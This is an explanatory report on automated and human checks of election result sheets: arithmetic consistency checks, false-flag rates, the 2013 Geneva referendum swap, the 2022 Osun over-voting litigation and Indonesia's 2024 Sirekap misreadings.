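# Human oversight of automated checks on election results

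## How polling-unit results are added up and checked

Election results management is the work of turning counted ballots into a declared winner. In most countries it begins on paper. Officials count the votes at the polling unit, the place where people cast them, and write the figures on a result sheet. Other officials then add the figures from these sheets into totals for wards, districts and the whole contest, a step called collation. Warner, Harris and colleagues (2021) report in *Hidden in Plain Sight?* that 77 per cent of countries compile results at the polling unit before sending them on.

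McDermott, Prochko and Chaudhary (2022), in *Cybersecurity of Election Results Management Systems*, trace counting at polling units to the fear that police or soldiers would take ballot boxes to a remote centre and rig the count there. Once local counting became normal, cheats targeted the result sheets on their way to the district office. Election authorities responded with tamper-evident envelopes, copies for the parties' agents and a copy posted on the wall outside. More recently, many have also begun sending results electronically, which gives the public an early total and officials a second record to compare with the paper one.

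With the figures in digital form, a program can compare thousands of sheets in seconds and flag any that do not agree. A flag means only that a result needs attention, so somebody still has to find out whether an official miscounted, a machine misread a digit or a party agent forged a sheet. Quite often, the result was correct. A flag on a result that correctly records the count is a wrong flag, and a wrong result that no check flags is a missed error. Human oversight of these systems consists largely of telling such cases apart, under time pressure and scrutiny from the losing side.

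### From the ballot box to the declared total

Nigeria is a useful example because its National Assembly's *Electoral Act, 2026* sets out in detail the route a result takes. The presiding officer, who runs the polling unit, takes each voter's card and confirms the voter's identity with an electronic device, the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS). Voters who pass are called accredited voters, and the ballot box should not contain more ballots than there are accredited voters. *From Accreditation to Declaration* (2026), a factsheet from the Nigerian advocacy group PLAC, warns that an error at this point weakens every later step.

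When the poll closes, officials sort the ballots into piles and count them. A ballot can land in the wrong pile, two can stick together, or an official can reject a valid one. These mistakes are the hardest to find later because all subsequent records are based on this count. In Nigeria, a candidate or agent who is present may demand a recount, but only one.

The presiding officer then writes the figures on the result sheet (Form EC8A), signs and stamps it, and asks the party agents to countersign. Each agent gets a duplicate and the original goes to the next level, according to *Collation and Declaration of Results*, a page from Nigeria's election commission (INEC). In *The Quality of Vote Tallies*, Challú, Seira and Simpser (2020) examined every polling unit in five Mexican national elections and found inconsistent figures on more than 40 per cent of the tallies. They found no sign of a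 partisan pattern, but poll workers with less schooling, more work or a more complicated tally made more mistakes.

Next, somebody photographs the sheet. The image may be blurred or cropped, or show the wrong sheet. McDermott and colleagues point out that when officials fill in several copies at once on carbonless paper, the bottom copy may be too faint to read.

**Machine reading** turns the image into numbers. The obvious error is a misread digit, which is common with handwriting, as Indonesia found in 2024. A less obvious error is a correct digit in the wrong place. *TableVision* (Zhou and Snyder, 2026), a study of software for old printed election returns, describes an extraction of the 1894 returns for Delaware County, Iowa, in which the software mistook the line for Union township for a heading. No digit was wrong, but the county's column totals were too low by exactly that township's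 vote.

Where people type in the figures instead, they sometimes make mistakes. The think tank CEPR's *Escobari and Hoover Are Careless with the Official Data*, a critique of two researchers' work on Bolivia's 2019 election, mentions a sheet whose total of valid votes was entered in the database as 109 instead of 189, which gave one candidate 153 per cent of the vote.

**Sending** the results can also cause problems if a connection fails, a message arrives twice, or an outsider forges one. McDermott and colleagues note that the system in Zambia used whatever connection it could get, and that a text message could carry the numbers but not an image of the sheet. When a polling unit has a poor signal, the centre may therefore have no image to check the figures against until the paper arrives.

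The last step where errors can occur is **adding**. A collation officer can leave out a polling unit, enter one twice or copy a total wrongly. Each extra level of collation creates another chance for these mistakes, and India has five levels.

Many countries publish a quick running total with no legal force, then an official result once the signed paper results have reached higher-level election offices. *Cyber-Risks in Paper Voting* (Sommer, Schneider and colleagues, 2019) reports a gap of 3 to 30 days between the two, depending on the country. The countries it reviewed often sent preliminary figures by telephone, fax or ordinary email, none of which proves who sent a figure or that it arrived unchanged.

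### Seven checks on one sheet

An invented ward with three polling units and three candidates is enough to show how the checks work.

| | Unit 014 | Unit 015 | Unit 016 | Ward total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate X | 187 | 96 | 130 | 413 |
| Candidate Y | 143 | 121 | 118 | 382 |
| Candidate Z | 62 | 40 | 55 | 157 |
| Valid votes (V) | 392 | 257 | 303 | 952 |
| Rejected votes (R) | 15 | 8 | 11 | 34 |
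| Ballots cast (B) | 407 | 265 | 314 | 986 |
| Accredited voters (A) | 410 | 265 | 316 | 991 |
| Registered voters (N) | 640 | 480 | 505 | 1,625 |

Each row below applies one check to unit 014 or to the ward, with an error that breaks it.

| Check | Formula | With the true figures | An error it catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates' votes sum to valid votes | X + Y + Z = V | 187 + 143 + 62 = 392 | The presiding officer writes 178 for X, and the votes sum to 383 |
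| Valid plus rejected votes equal ballots cast | V + R = B | 392 + 15 = 407 | A typist enters 51 rejected votes for 15, which gives 443 |
| Ballots do not exceed accredited voters | B ≤ A | 407 ≤ 410 | Someone slips 50 extra ballots for X into the box; the sums agree, but 457 > 410 |
| Accredited voters do not exceed registered voters | A ≤ N | 410 ≤ 640 | A typist enters 4,100 accredited voters |
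| The sheet matches the transmitted figures | sheet = transmitted, figure by figure | 187 = 187, 143 = 143, and so on | Someone alters the paper on the road to 137 for X and 193 for Y; it still sums to 392 |
| Unit results sum to the ward total | X₀₁₄ + X₀₁₅ + X₀₁₆ = X for the ward | 187 + 96 + 130 = 413 | The collation officer skips unit 016 and declares 283 for X |
| No unit appears twice | each unit code occurs once | 014, 015, 016 | Unit 014 goes in twice; X's column adds up correctly to 600, but there are four rows for three units |

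The first four checks are arithmetic and need only the one sheet and the voter register. Comparing the sheet with the transmitted figures is a cross-record check, which works only if the two records exist separately. Nigerian law requires the collation officer to confirm, before announcing a total, that the number of accredited voters and the votes both agree with what the polling units transmitted. But if the network fails, collation relies on the paper sheet alone, so this check is unavailable in the places with the worst connections. PLAC also expects the double system to create inconsistencies of its own.

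Checks that require two figures to be equal are much stricter than checks that only require one figure not to exceed another. In unit 014, a cheat could add three ballots without exceeding the number of accredited voters. Because turnout was low, a cheat who could also create false accreditations could add another 230 before exceeding the number of registered voters.

Testing each sheet separately also matters. In the Bolivian data that CEPR discusses, the valid-vote totals written on the sheets came to 6,137,778 nationally, only 107 more than the 6,137,671 officials got by adding up the parties' votes. Yet the total on one sheet was 80 votes too low, and 22 others had zero in the valid-vote box despite recording votes for at least one party. Errors in the other direction had cancelled these out in the national total.

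A failed sum does not show which figure is wrong. On the sheet with 178 for candidate X, the candidates' votes add up to nine fewer than the valid-vote total, and a program could make them match by adding nine votes to X, Y or Z. The ballots-cast figure suggests that the valid-vote total is correct, but nothing on the sheet shows which candidate's figure is wrong. Zhou and Snyder's software never changes a digit to make a sum work, because a figure chosen that way would be distorted by any other mistakes in its column. The rule seems right for live elections too, since an automatic correction could give nine votes to the wrong candidate.

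Suppose the presiding officer in unit 014 counts correctly but writes the two leading candidates' results on each other's lines, 143 for X and 187 for Y. The votes still sum to 392, and the numbers of ballots, accredited voters and registered voters are unchanged. The transmitted figures match the photograph because it shows the sheet as written, and the ward total adds the units correctly. All seven checks pass, but Y wins the ward by 426 to 369 when X should have won it by 413 to 382.

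Zhou and Snyder reach the same conclusion using algebra. They divide the difference between a column's sum and its printed total into errors in the source, errors in which rows are included, and reading errors. Recording a column under the neighbouring candidate's name adds to none of these, so the difference stays at zero.

Whether a cross-record check catches swapped figures depends on the stage at which they were swapped. If a typist had swapped them after the sheet left the polling unit, a comparison with the sheet would have exposed the error. Here the error came first and was copied into every record, including the agents' duplicates. A statistical check, which tests whether a result is unusual beside others, might flag the swap if X normally won this unit by a landslide, but it would be much less likely to do so in a close contest. Otherwise, the error has to be caught by an agent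 who remembers the count or a person who goes back to the ballots.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Missed errors are one problem. The opposite one is arithmetical, and it catches out people who know perfectly well how good their check is.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 result sheets have been altered. A check flags 90 per cent of the altered sheets and 10 per cent of the sound ones. It therefore catches 90 altered sheets and misses ten, but it also wrongly flags 990 of the 9,900 sound sheets. Only 90 of the 1,080 flagged sheets, or 8.3 per cent, have been altered.

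The general formula is a case of Bayes' theorem. Let p be the share of sheets with an altered result, s the share of those that the check catches, and f the share of sound sheets that it flags. Then

share of flags that are right = p × s / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

With p at 0.01, s at 0.9 and f at 0.1 this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 0.083.

Raising the catch rate s to 1 lifts the share of correct flags only to 9.2 per cent, while cutting f from 10 per cent to 1 per cent lifts it to 48 per cent. A vendor who advertises only the catch rate therefore leaves out the more important number, f. The amount of fraud matters just as much. If 10 per cent of the sheets were altered, half of the original check's flags would be correct. The same software can therefore be useful in an election with widespread fraud and produce mostly false alarms in one with little, and nobody knows beforehand which kind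 of election it is.

Officials could require two checks to flag a sheet before they act. If the two made their mistakes independently and each had the rates above, 81 correct flags and 99 false ones would remain. That is a far better ratio, but missed errors would rise from 10 to 19. In practice, the mistakes are probably not independent, because one badly written sheet will often fail several checks.

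For arithmetic checks, 10 per cent may be too low a figure for f. If 40 per cent of sound sheets had inconsistent figures, roughly the Mexican rate, the check would raise 3,960 wrong flags and 90 right ones, so about one flag in 45 would be right. This comparison is rough, because some of the Mexican inconsistencies may have concealed a wrong vote count. Election disputes often overlook the difference between figures that do not add up, which the program detects correctly, and wrong vote counts for candidates. The same flag can result from forgery or from an official forgetting to fill in the rejected-ballots box.

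The failure rate also depends on how many figures go into one sum. In old printed returns from Wisconsin, Zhou and Snyder found about 1.1 defects per 1,000 figures in general elections. The chance that a column of R rows failed its check followed the formula 1 − (1 − θ)^R, where θ is the defect rate. That chance is 1.1 per cent for 10 rows, 10 per cent for 100 and 28 per cent for 300, even though the individual figures are equally accurate. Of 2,201 columns in their test, 118 failed because the printed page itself was wrong, although two readers had confirmed that every figure matched the page. In their theory, the best length for a block of rows under one total is about 1/√θ, or some 30 rows at this defect rate. Modern result sheets are handwritten and the rates will differ, but the same reasoning supports checking at ward level rather than waiting for a large district total to fail.

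The check in the example can still be useful. A flagged sheet is about eight times as likely to be altered as one picked at random, and reviewers could find 90 of the 100 altered sheets by reading 1,080 instead of 10,000. Whether the check is worth using depends on what happens after a sheet is flagged. VoxDev's *The impact of human error in vote tallies* lists Argentina, Austria, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Denmark, Ecuador, Honduras, Mexico and Spain among the countries where inconsistent figures give a legal basis for requesting a recount. A recount prompted by a wrong flag takes some hours of work. Under the Nigerian Act, a presiding officer who finds more votes than accredited voters must cancel the polling unit's result. The voters there get another poll, unless the commission is satisfied that their votes would not substantially affect the outcome. If no new poll is held, wrongly flagging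 a sheet for excess votes can deprive several hundred people of their vote.

### Geneva, 2013

On 22 September 2013 Swiss voters decided three national questions, among them a new Epidemics Act and a change to the Labour Act. The official result appeared that November in the Swiss Federal Council's *Bundesratsbeschluss über das Ergebnis der Volksabstimmung vom 22. September 2013* (2013). Geneva's figures in it were wrong, and the Swiss Federal Council's corrected *Bundesratsbeschluss* (2014) later replaced it. For the Epidemics Act, the two versions give these figures for the canton:

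| Epidemics Act, Geneva | Yes | No | Blank | Invalid | Ballots received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First official result | 63,980 | 48,010 | 3,616 | 22 | 115,628 |
| Corrected result | 85,114 | 24,319 | 6,173 | 22 | 115,628 |

Somebody had swapped Geneva's results for the Epidemics Act and the Labour Act. This is the same error as the swap in unit 014, but for a whole canton, and it passes the same arithmetic check because both rows add up to 115,628. Geneva had also recorded the same number of ballots and the same number of invalid ones in both votes, so a turnout check would not have found the error either. The national totals were correct sums of the cantons' figures, but Geneva's figures in each total came from the other vote.

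The preliminary results provided a second record. Sommer and colleagues compared preliminary and final results for 84 Swiss referendums between 2009 and 2019. They found that Geneva's first official result on the Epidemics Act, which had legal force, differed from the preliminary one by 44,821 of 109,433 votes, or 41 per cent. (They appear to have added the gap in yes votes to the gap in no votes; the sum is 44,825 on the corrected figures.) The correction came eight months later, and the new figures differed from the preliminary ones by 18 votes. Both laws had passed nationally in either version, which may be why the correction took so long.

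A simple comparison of preliminary and final results would have shown the error, provided that officials allowed some tolerance. None of the 84 preliminary results matched its final result exactly, so a program that required an exact match would have flagged every referendum for ten years. Apart from the Geneva error, the largest gap in any canton was 2.72 per cent, in Jura. A threshold of 3 per cent would have flagged only Geneva's Epidemics Act result. Newspapers had published the figures needed for the comparison the day after the vote.

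## The over-voting dispute in Osun, Nigeria, 2022

In Osun State, in south-western Nigeria, the losing candidate in the 2022 election for governor compared the result sheets with voter accreditation data that still had gaps. The comparison flagged 744 polling units for over-voting, and a tribunal annulled the winner's election on that basis in January 2023. Two higher courts restored it within four months, mainly because the petition relied on the wrong record.

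### Three records of one number

The Independent National Electoral Commission (INEC) accredits voters with a device called the BVAS, which matches each voter's fingerprint or face to the register and counts the matches. After voting, the presiding officer uses it to photograph the result sheet, Form EC8A, and upload the image to the INEC Result Viewing Portal (IReV), where anyone who opens an account can see it. INEC's then chairman, Mahmood Yakubu, said in *Improvements in Election Result Management in Nigeria* (2022) that all 3,763 result sheets from Osun had reached the portal.

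The presiding officer copies the number of accredited voters from the device onto the sheet, and the device also sends it to INEC's server. The Court of Appeal later noted in *Adeleke Ademola Jackson Nurudeen v. Adegboyega Isiaka Oyetola & Ors*, as reported by Legalpedia, that the device can work offline during voting but needs a connection to upload. The server's copy of the number can therefore arrive late.

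Section 51 of the Electoral Act 2022, which governed this election, cancelled a polling unit's whole result if it had more votes than accredited voters (over-voting), as the 2026 Act also does. Under INEC's *Regulations and Guidelines for the Conduct of Elections, 2022* (2022), officials then add up everyone who collected a voter's card in the cancelled units. If that total is smaller than the leader's margin, they can declare a winner. Otherwise, they must first hold a new vote in those units.

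The regulations also provide for a human check on election night that does not need the server. The presiding officer takes the device and the paper sheet to the ward collation centre, where the collation officer compares the two.

### Two reports from one server

INEC declared Ademola Adeleke of the Peoples Democratic Party (PDP) the winner on 17 July, the day after the vote. allAfrica gives the totals as 403,371 for Adeleke and 375,027 for the incumbent, Gboyega Oyetola of the All Progressives Congress (APC), a margin of 28,344.

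Oyetola's side asked INEC for the accreditation data and received a certified report from the server on 27 July, according to TheWill's *INEC Admits Over Voting In Osun Guber Poll*. An APC member compared it with the result sheets and concluded that 749 polling units in ten local government areas had over-voted. The petitioners later reduced this to 744. They filed their case on 5 August, as Peoples Gazette reports. (They also accused Adeleke of forging certificates, a claim that failed separately.)

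INEC then produced a second report for Adeleke's side, which had different figures and which it called "synchronised". Oluwole Osaze-Uzzi, a former INEC director, explained in Channels Television's *Not All Data Was Transmitted When APC Obtained BVAS Server Report* (2023) that the word meant INEC had gone back and examined each device, and had found that some data had never reached the server.

Abimbola Oladunjoye, a deputy director in INEC's technology department, told the tribunal that INEC certified the first report because the law set a deadline for answering such requests. "We had to issue what we had as at that time," she said, according to TheCable's *‘Data wasn’t synchronised’*. She conceded that she had never marked the report as interim. INEC sources told Vanguard that it should have been labelled that way. Stating at the top how many of the devices used had finished uploading would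 have been better still.

### How a slow upload looks like over-voting

Unit 014 in the invented ward had 410 accredited voters and 407 ballots. Suppose it was busy enough to need two devices. A witness for Adeleke said in Abubakar's *Overvoting occurred in six polling units* (2022) that large units do sometimes use two, although each unit has only one Form EC8A.

| Where the count comes from | Device 1 | Device 2 | Accredited voters | Ballots | Apparent excess |
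|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The devices themselves | 230 | 180 | 410 | 407 | None |
| Server, before device 2 uploads | 230 | 0 | 230 | 407 | 177 |
| Server, with ten records missing | 230 | 170 | 400 | 407 | 7 |
| Server, after both finish | 230 | 180 | 410 | 407 | None |

Nothing improper happened in this unit, but a comparison made too early would wrongly show 177 extra ballots. A similar error could occur if officials replaced a faulty device during the day and the server had received only the replacement's data.

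Very little data has to be missing. If A is the true number of accredited voters, B the number of ballots and m the number of accreditation records missing from the server, the check raises a wrong flag on a sound unit whenever

m > A − B

Most people who go through accreditation then vote, so the number of accredited voters is usually only slightly higher than the number of votes. In unit 014 the difference is three, so four missing accreditation records are enough to make it look as if over-voting took place.

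Missing records lower the number of accredited voters without changing the number of ballots, so they can create an apparent over-vote but cannot hide a real one. A unit that passes the check on incomplete data would also pass on complete data. An early server report is therefore a reasonable basis for clearing a unit, if the device's own count is accurate, but a poor basis for cancelling its result.

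### The tribunal's arithmetic

Election petitions for governor start in a tribunal, which in this case had three members. On 27 January 2023, two of them ruled for Oyetola. Akintayo's *Details of Osun Tribunal Judgement Emerge as Oyetola Celebrates* gives their reasons. INEC had issued the first report, had not marked it as incomplete, and had never withdrawn it. The other side's witnesses had admitted over-voting. The majority also thought the voter register was unnecessary because the law made the BVAS the means of accreditation. According to ThisDay's *Osun Tribunal Puts INEC on Edge over BVAS* (2023), they thought that issuing two different reports amounted to tampering.

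Some of this is persuasive. A losing candidate should not have to guess that a certified document is a draft, and a corrected version that appears after the case has begun will look suspicious even if it is accurate. But INEC's failure to label the report does not change how many people voted in Ede South.

Uthman (2023), in *Contentious Or Landmark*, gives the votes that the tribunal deducted:

| | Adeleke | Oyetola | Lead |
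|---|---|---|---|
| Declared by INEC | 403,371 | 375,027 | Adeleke by 28,344 |
| Cancelled in 744 units | 112,705 | 60,096 | |
| Remaining | 290,666 | 314,931 | Oyetola by 24,265 |

The alleged excess in those units was 10,154 votes, or about 14 per unit. Even if all of these votes had gone to Adeleke, he would still have led by 18,190 after they were subtracted. The winner changed because the tribunal cancelled all 172,801 votes for the two candidates in these units, about 17 for each allegedly excess vote. Adeleke had won the disputed units by almost two to one, but that is weak evidence about who cheated, because a petitioner has little reason to challenge units that he won.

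The tribunal applied the cancellation but ordered no new poll. Even after subtracting the alleged excess, at least 160,000 people must have held voter's cards in the 744 units, far more than the winning margin of 28,344. Under INEC's rule, no winner could be declared until those units had voted again. Akin Bajepade, a Lagos lawyer, told Uthman that the tribunal should have removed only the excess votes or ordered a rerun. Rahman Okunade, a former chairman of the local bar association, replied that Section 136 of the Act let a tribunal deduct invalid votes and declare the other candidate the winner. If Okunade is right, judges can replace the governor six months after the election because of over-voting that would have led to a fresh vote if an official had found it on election night.

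The third member, Justice Ogbuli, dissented. He held that the petitioners could not prove over-voting without the voter register, and Osaze-Uzzi says the judge also preferred the device's record to the server's. Adeleke stayed in office while he appealed.

### What the higher courts wanted

The Court of Appeal reversed the decision on 24 March 2023. It held that a petitioner had to produce the voter register, the result sheets and the devices, and prove the case polling unit by polling unit. Section 137 of the 2022 Act had relaxed the old rules by letting petitioners do without witnesses where certified documents "manifestly" showed a breach. The court did not think the server report met that test, because somebody had to compare it with hundreds of result sheets. In its view, the petitioners should have demonstrated that comparison in open court, but the tribunal had relied on a table from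 their lawyers. The Sun reports that the court also ordered Oyetola and the APC to pay 500,000 naira in costs.

On 9 May the Supreme Court unanimously agreed. Chima's *Adegboyega Isiaka Oyetola & Ors. v Independent National Electoral Commission*, a summary with long extracts from the judgment, gives the reasoning. The device records accreditation directly, and the server holds only what the device has sent. The petitioners' own witnesses had said that a lost connection, a flat battery or a badly pressed button could prevent the data from being sent. A report printed from the server was therefore "third-hand evidence", a phrase quoted in TheCable's *INEC not bound to electronically transmit results, says supreme court*.

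The court wanted the device's record and Form EC8A as proof of over-voting. It also wanted the voter register where a petitioner claimed, as Oyetola did, that people had voted without accreditation. The court was less clear about whether the device itself had to be produced. In one passage it suggests producing the device along with an INEC certificate of its figures, while in another it accepts the device's record or a certified copy of such a certificate. The difference is considerable for anyone planning a petition over several hundred units.

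The court also excluded the analysis of the petitioners' main witness, who belonged to the APC, had worked for Oyetola and had helped to write the petition. "It was an analysis from an answer and not from a question," Justice Agim wrote. The court further held that the tribunal's judgment was a nullity because the tribunal had dismissed Adeleke's preliminary objections together without considering each one.

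### How many units really over-voted?

None of this establishes that the election was clean. The courts decided that the petitioners had not proved over-voting, and the available counts differ enormously:

| Record compared with the result sheets | Units said to have over-voted | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|
| First server report | 744 | Oyetola's witness, an APC member |
| Second, synchronised report | More than 100 | An aide to Oyetola |
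| The devices | 6 | Adeleke's paid expert |

The aide's figure comes from Access News' *How BVAS exposed alleged rigging machine*. The count of six comes from Samuel Oduntan, a statistician who examined the devices under INEC's supervision. If he was right, 738 of the 744 flags were wrong. The counts are lower the closer the evidence is to the device, as one would expect if missing uploads had caused most of the flags. They are also lower when they come from Adeleke's camp rather than Oyetola's.

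Critics of the winning side have a better argument than one based on the first report alone. The Nation's *How BVAS came to judgement in Osun* (2023), by a writer who was in Oyetola's Government House on election day, points out that both reports showed over-voting and that Adeleke's lawyer disowned the second. If synchronisation had filled all the gaps, any over-voting the second report still showed should have been real.

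Under cross-examination, Oladunjoye agreed that there was "seemingly over-voting" in several units. She explained that she said "seemingly" because the proper comparison was between Form EC8A and the physical device. Her written statement put the accredited voters in one Ede South unit at 388, but a server report had 313, which left an apparent excess of 75. In three other units, the figures were 830 against 793, 402 against 263, and 448 against 224. In the last pair, one figure is exactly half the other, perhaps because the report left out one of two devices or because somebody counted one device twice.

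Press accounts disagree on which report the lawyer was reading from. TheCable describes it as the petitioners' copy. If so, missing uploads easily explain the gap. But News Express, carrying a report from The Punch, says the 313 came from the report INEC had tendered, as does Abubakar's account of Oduntan's cross-examination. The tribunal also referred to admissions based on the synchronised report. The second version therefore seems more likely. If it is correct, synchronisation had not corrected this unit's figure, even though Oduntan said the device itself showed 388. Either INEC's second report was still incomplete or something was wrong with the 388.

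After the tribunal's ruling, The Whistler's *INEC REC Admits Over-Voting During Osun Election, Says BVAS Exposed Crime* quoted INEC's commissioner for Osun, Mutiu Agboke, as saying that politicians and INEC staff had deliberately bypassed the BVAS. His office called the reports "incorrect and mischievous", according to The Whistler's *This Is Mischievous*. The quotations are long and fairly specific, which makes the denial hard to accept in full, but they contain no figures, so they don't show whether the problem affected six polling units or 744.

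Over-voting in more than a hundred units would be a serious failure, but cancelling those units' results probably wouldn't have made Oyetola governor. Adeleke led by an average of 71 votes in the disputed units, so cancelling a hundred typical ones would have reduced his overall lead of 28,344 by about 7,100. Erasing it would have required cancelling about 400. A hundred cancellations could still have required a new poll, because INEC's rule compares the lead with the number of cardholders in the cancelled units. An average of 284 cardholders per unit would have been enough, which seems plausible because the two main candidates alone averaged 232 votes per unit.

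Observers' projections could not settle the question either, because a projection based on the votes announced at sampled polling units cannot show whether each ballot came from an accredited voter. The same limit applies to Osun's 2026 election, in which Yiaga Africa, a Nigerian civic group, found that INEC's results fell within its projections, according to allAfrica's *INEC Results Fall Within Independent Projections* (2026).

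### Could a true case have succeeded?

The Supreme Court chose the right record. Server data that can only err towards over-voting should not be enough to cancel 172,801 votes, and by Oduntan's count the court's rule prevented hundreds of wrong cancellations. The better evidence was also available. Peoples Gazette reports that a tribunal ordered INEC on 2 September 2022 to let Adeleke's side inspect the election materials. Oduntan's examination followed that order. Oyetola's lawyers built their case on the server report, but they could presumably have sought the same access.

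The burden of proof is harder to defend, because the court presumed that the official check had worked in a case about whether it had. Regulations require collation officers to check the number of accredited voters against the device, so the court presumed that the two agreed in any result an officer had accepted. A challenger could rebut this only with the device. Yet all the disputed results had passed through ward collation, including six that the winner's own expert considered over-voted, which the officers had either missed or let through.

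INEC, one of the parties Oyetola was suing, also held the devices. In Legalpedia's *Adegboyega Isiaka Oyetola & Ors v. Independent National Electoral Commission*, the court says the petitioners' evidence was so weak that the other side had nothing to disprove. INEC therefore never had to explain, unit by unit, why its two reports differed.

The court's account of the server is not entirely convincing either. It held that no law required presiding officers to send accreditation figures to INEC's database, which it treated as a record for use after the election. But Yakubu's speech quotes Section 64 of the Act, under which collation officers must compare a result with the number of accredited voters "transmitted directly from polling units". In a dispute, they must use both the device and the transmitted data, which seems hard to do if nobody had to transmit anything.

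Requiring proof for each polling unit also makes small-scale cheating across a whole state the hardest kind to prove, although it is one of the more plausible ways to steal a governorship. A petitioner who needs to overturn a margin of 50 votes may have to examine only one or two devices, but one who suspects 14 extra ballots in each of 744 units needs to examine hundreds and demonstrate each one in court.

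INEC's lawyer brought the devices to the tribunal, which admitted 976 of them as evidence and ordered those from the disputed areas into the custody of the Central Bank in Osogbo. The Supreme Court still counted it against the petitioners that they had not tendered the devices themselves. Naheem Adekilekun, a lawyer whom Uthman interviewed, thought that the tribunal should have checked the devices when the two reports conflicted. At five minutes per device, one team could have read all 976 in about 81 hours, and the case lasted almost six months.

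## Misread result sheets in Indonesia, 2024

When Indonesia elected a president on 14 February 2024, software misread the handwriting on many of the result sheets. The election commission (KPU) published the software's figures before anyone had checked them, and within hours its website showed candidates with hundreds of votes they had not won. Over the next two weeks, staff corrected the presidential figures for more than 150,000 polling units. The official count went ahead on paper, and Prabowo Subianto won by a landslide.

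### From the result sheet to the website

Indonesia had 823,236 polling units. The official count goes through six levels and takes several weeks, and the wait has often led to accusations of rigging and sometimes to violence, as Anindya (2024), in *Indonesia rushed out a vote-counting app for this year's election*, explains. The KPU therefore wanted a quick preliminary result. In 2019 poll workers had copied the figures onto smaller forms, which officials scanned at the regency or city office, and staff had typed in the votes. For 2024 the KPU introduced an app called Sirekap to read the figures from a photograph. Its witnesses described the system in the Constitutional Court of Indonesia's *IT Expert Reveals Three Sources of Sirekap Issues* (2024). In outline, it worked like this:

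1. Poll workers count the ballots and write the figures on a large result sheet.
2. One of them photographs the sheet with a phone registered with the KPU.
3. Software turns the handwritten figures into numbers.
4. The photograph and the numbers go to the KPU's server, and the party agents get a PDF copy of the sheet.
5. The public website shows the photograph and the numbers, and adds the numbers to a running total.
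6. Officials collate the results from the paper records, starting in the subdistrict.

The paper and electronic routes partly overlapped. A KPU official told the court that Sirekap also supplied the initial data for collation. Where its data differed from the subdistrict's paper form, officials had to correct Sirekap.

### How 39 votes became 839

A lawyer complained to the ethics council for election officials, DKPP (2024), about six polling units. The election supervisory agency, Bawaslu, then gave the council these figures for the three candidates, in ballot order (Anies Baswedan, Prabowo, Ganjar Pranowo):

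| Polling unit | On the result sheet | On the website | Website total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hutuo 901 | 6, 39, 1 | 6, 839, 1 | 846 |
| Sei Mencirim 009 | 47, 167, 29 | 7, 757, 24 | 788 |
| Kotasan 010 | 46, 130, 20 | 46, 830, 20 | 896 |
| Bantur 035 | 17, 136, 46 | 17, 136188, 46 | 136,251 |
| Pulo Gebang 054 | 108, 74, 16 | 108, 748, 160 | 1,016 |
| Banda Masen 7 | 173, 32, 2 | 73, 32, 2 | 107 |

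In some of these cases, the software mistook one digit for another. Idham Holik, a KPU member, said in Antara's *KPU klaim salah input Sirekap karena kesalahan manusia dan sistem* (2024) that it had read 3 as 8 and 2 as 7. In Kotasan, it apparently read a 1 as an 8.

Other errors seem to come from the position of the digits. If a form has separate boxes for hundreds, tens and units, 39 should be written as 039. Without the leading zero, the software may read a stray mark or the edge of the empty box as a digit and produce 839. It may also put the two digits it finds in the first two places and add a third, which would turn 16 into 160 and 74 into 748. This is an inference from the figures, because DKPP did not trace the cause of each error. In Banda Masen, the software dropped the first digit instead.

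Marsudi Wahyu Kisworo, a professor of information technology who testified for the KPU, gave the court three general causes. Handwriting varied across more than 800,000 polling units, with some people closing the top of a 4 and others leaving it open. Phone cameras produced dark or yellowish images, and folds in the paper confused the software. One of Sirekap's developers told Anindya that the team had trained the software on handwriting samples they had gathered and on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. This training may not have prepared it for creased sheets photographed at night on cheap phones.

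The software also affected how officials corrected the paper sheets. Normally they cross out a wrong figure with two lines, write the right one and initial it, which leaves the original visible. Sirekap could not read such corrections, so the KPU had poll workers use correction fluid on the large sheet. This seems a bad trade, because the paper was the record that counted and correction fluid hides the original figure, which a reviewer would want to see in a dispute.

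### What 93 per cent accuracy means

Marsudi testified that character recognition was 99 per cent accurate in principle but at most 93 per cent accurate in use. It is unclear from the court's account of his testimony whether these were percentages of digits, complete numbers or sheets.

Suppose they apply to single digits. Three candidates with three digits each make nine digits, and if the errors are independent, the software reads the whole sheet correctly with probability a⁹, where a is the accuracy for one digit. That gives 0.99⁹ = 0.91 and 0.93⁹ = 0.52. At 93 per cent, almost half of all sheets would contain an error. The other two interpretations are much kinder:

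| What the accuracy rate applies to | Sheets without an error at 99% | Sheets without an error at 93% | Sheets with an error at 93%, out of 823,236 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each digit (nine per sheet) | 91% | 52% | 395,000 |
| Each candidate's votes (three per sheet) | 97% | 80% | 161,000 |
| The whole sheet | 99% | 93% | 58,000 |

Real errors cluster on particular sheets, because one dark photograph can spoil all nine digits. The same error rate per digit would therefore affect fewer sheets, but with more errors on each. An election authority can still learn very little from the accuracy rate for single digits until it has worked out the rate for whole sheets. Poor character recognition also caused trouble in Honduras in 2025.

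### How many sheets were wrong?

Two volunteer groups compared the website with the result sheets. Kawal Pemilu ("guarding the election") has used crowdsourced data to monitor counts since 2014, and JagaSuara rechecked the Sirekap data after the vote. Their totals and the KPU's seem to contradict each other, but they measured different things:

| Count | Who gave it | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
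| 2,325 polling units | KPU, 15 February | Misreadings detected so far, with 358,775 units uploaded |
| 1,223 polling units | KPU, 19 February | Misreadings not yet corrected, with 586,646 units uploaded |
| 154,541 polling units | KPU, 27 February | Presidential figures corrected since 15 February |
| 7,681 discrepancies | Kawal Pemilu | Differences that volunteers found between the website and the polling units' figures |
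| About 19,000 polling units | JagaSuara, 2 April | Errors found on rechecking, 3,075 of them repaired and 16,095 not |

The first count comes from Rumah Pemilu's *KPU Acknowledges Mistake in Sirekap Data Conversion* (2024), which quotes KPU chair Hasyim Asy'ari as saying that Sirekap would detect any conversion errors. It therefore counted only the errors that Sirekap had flagged. The KPU later conceded to DKPP that it could not know about misreadings the system had failed to detect.

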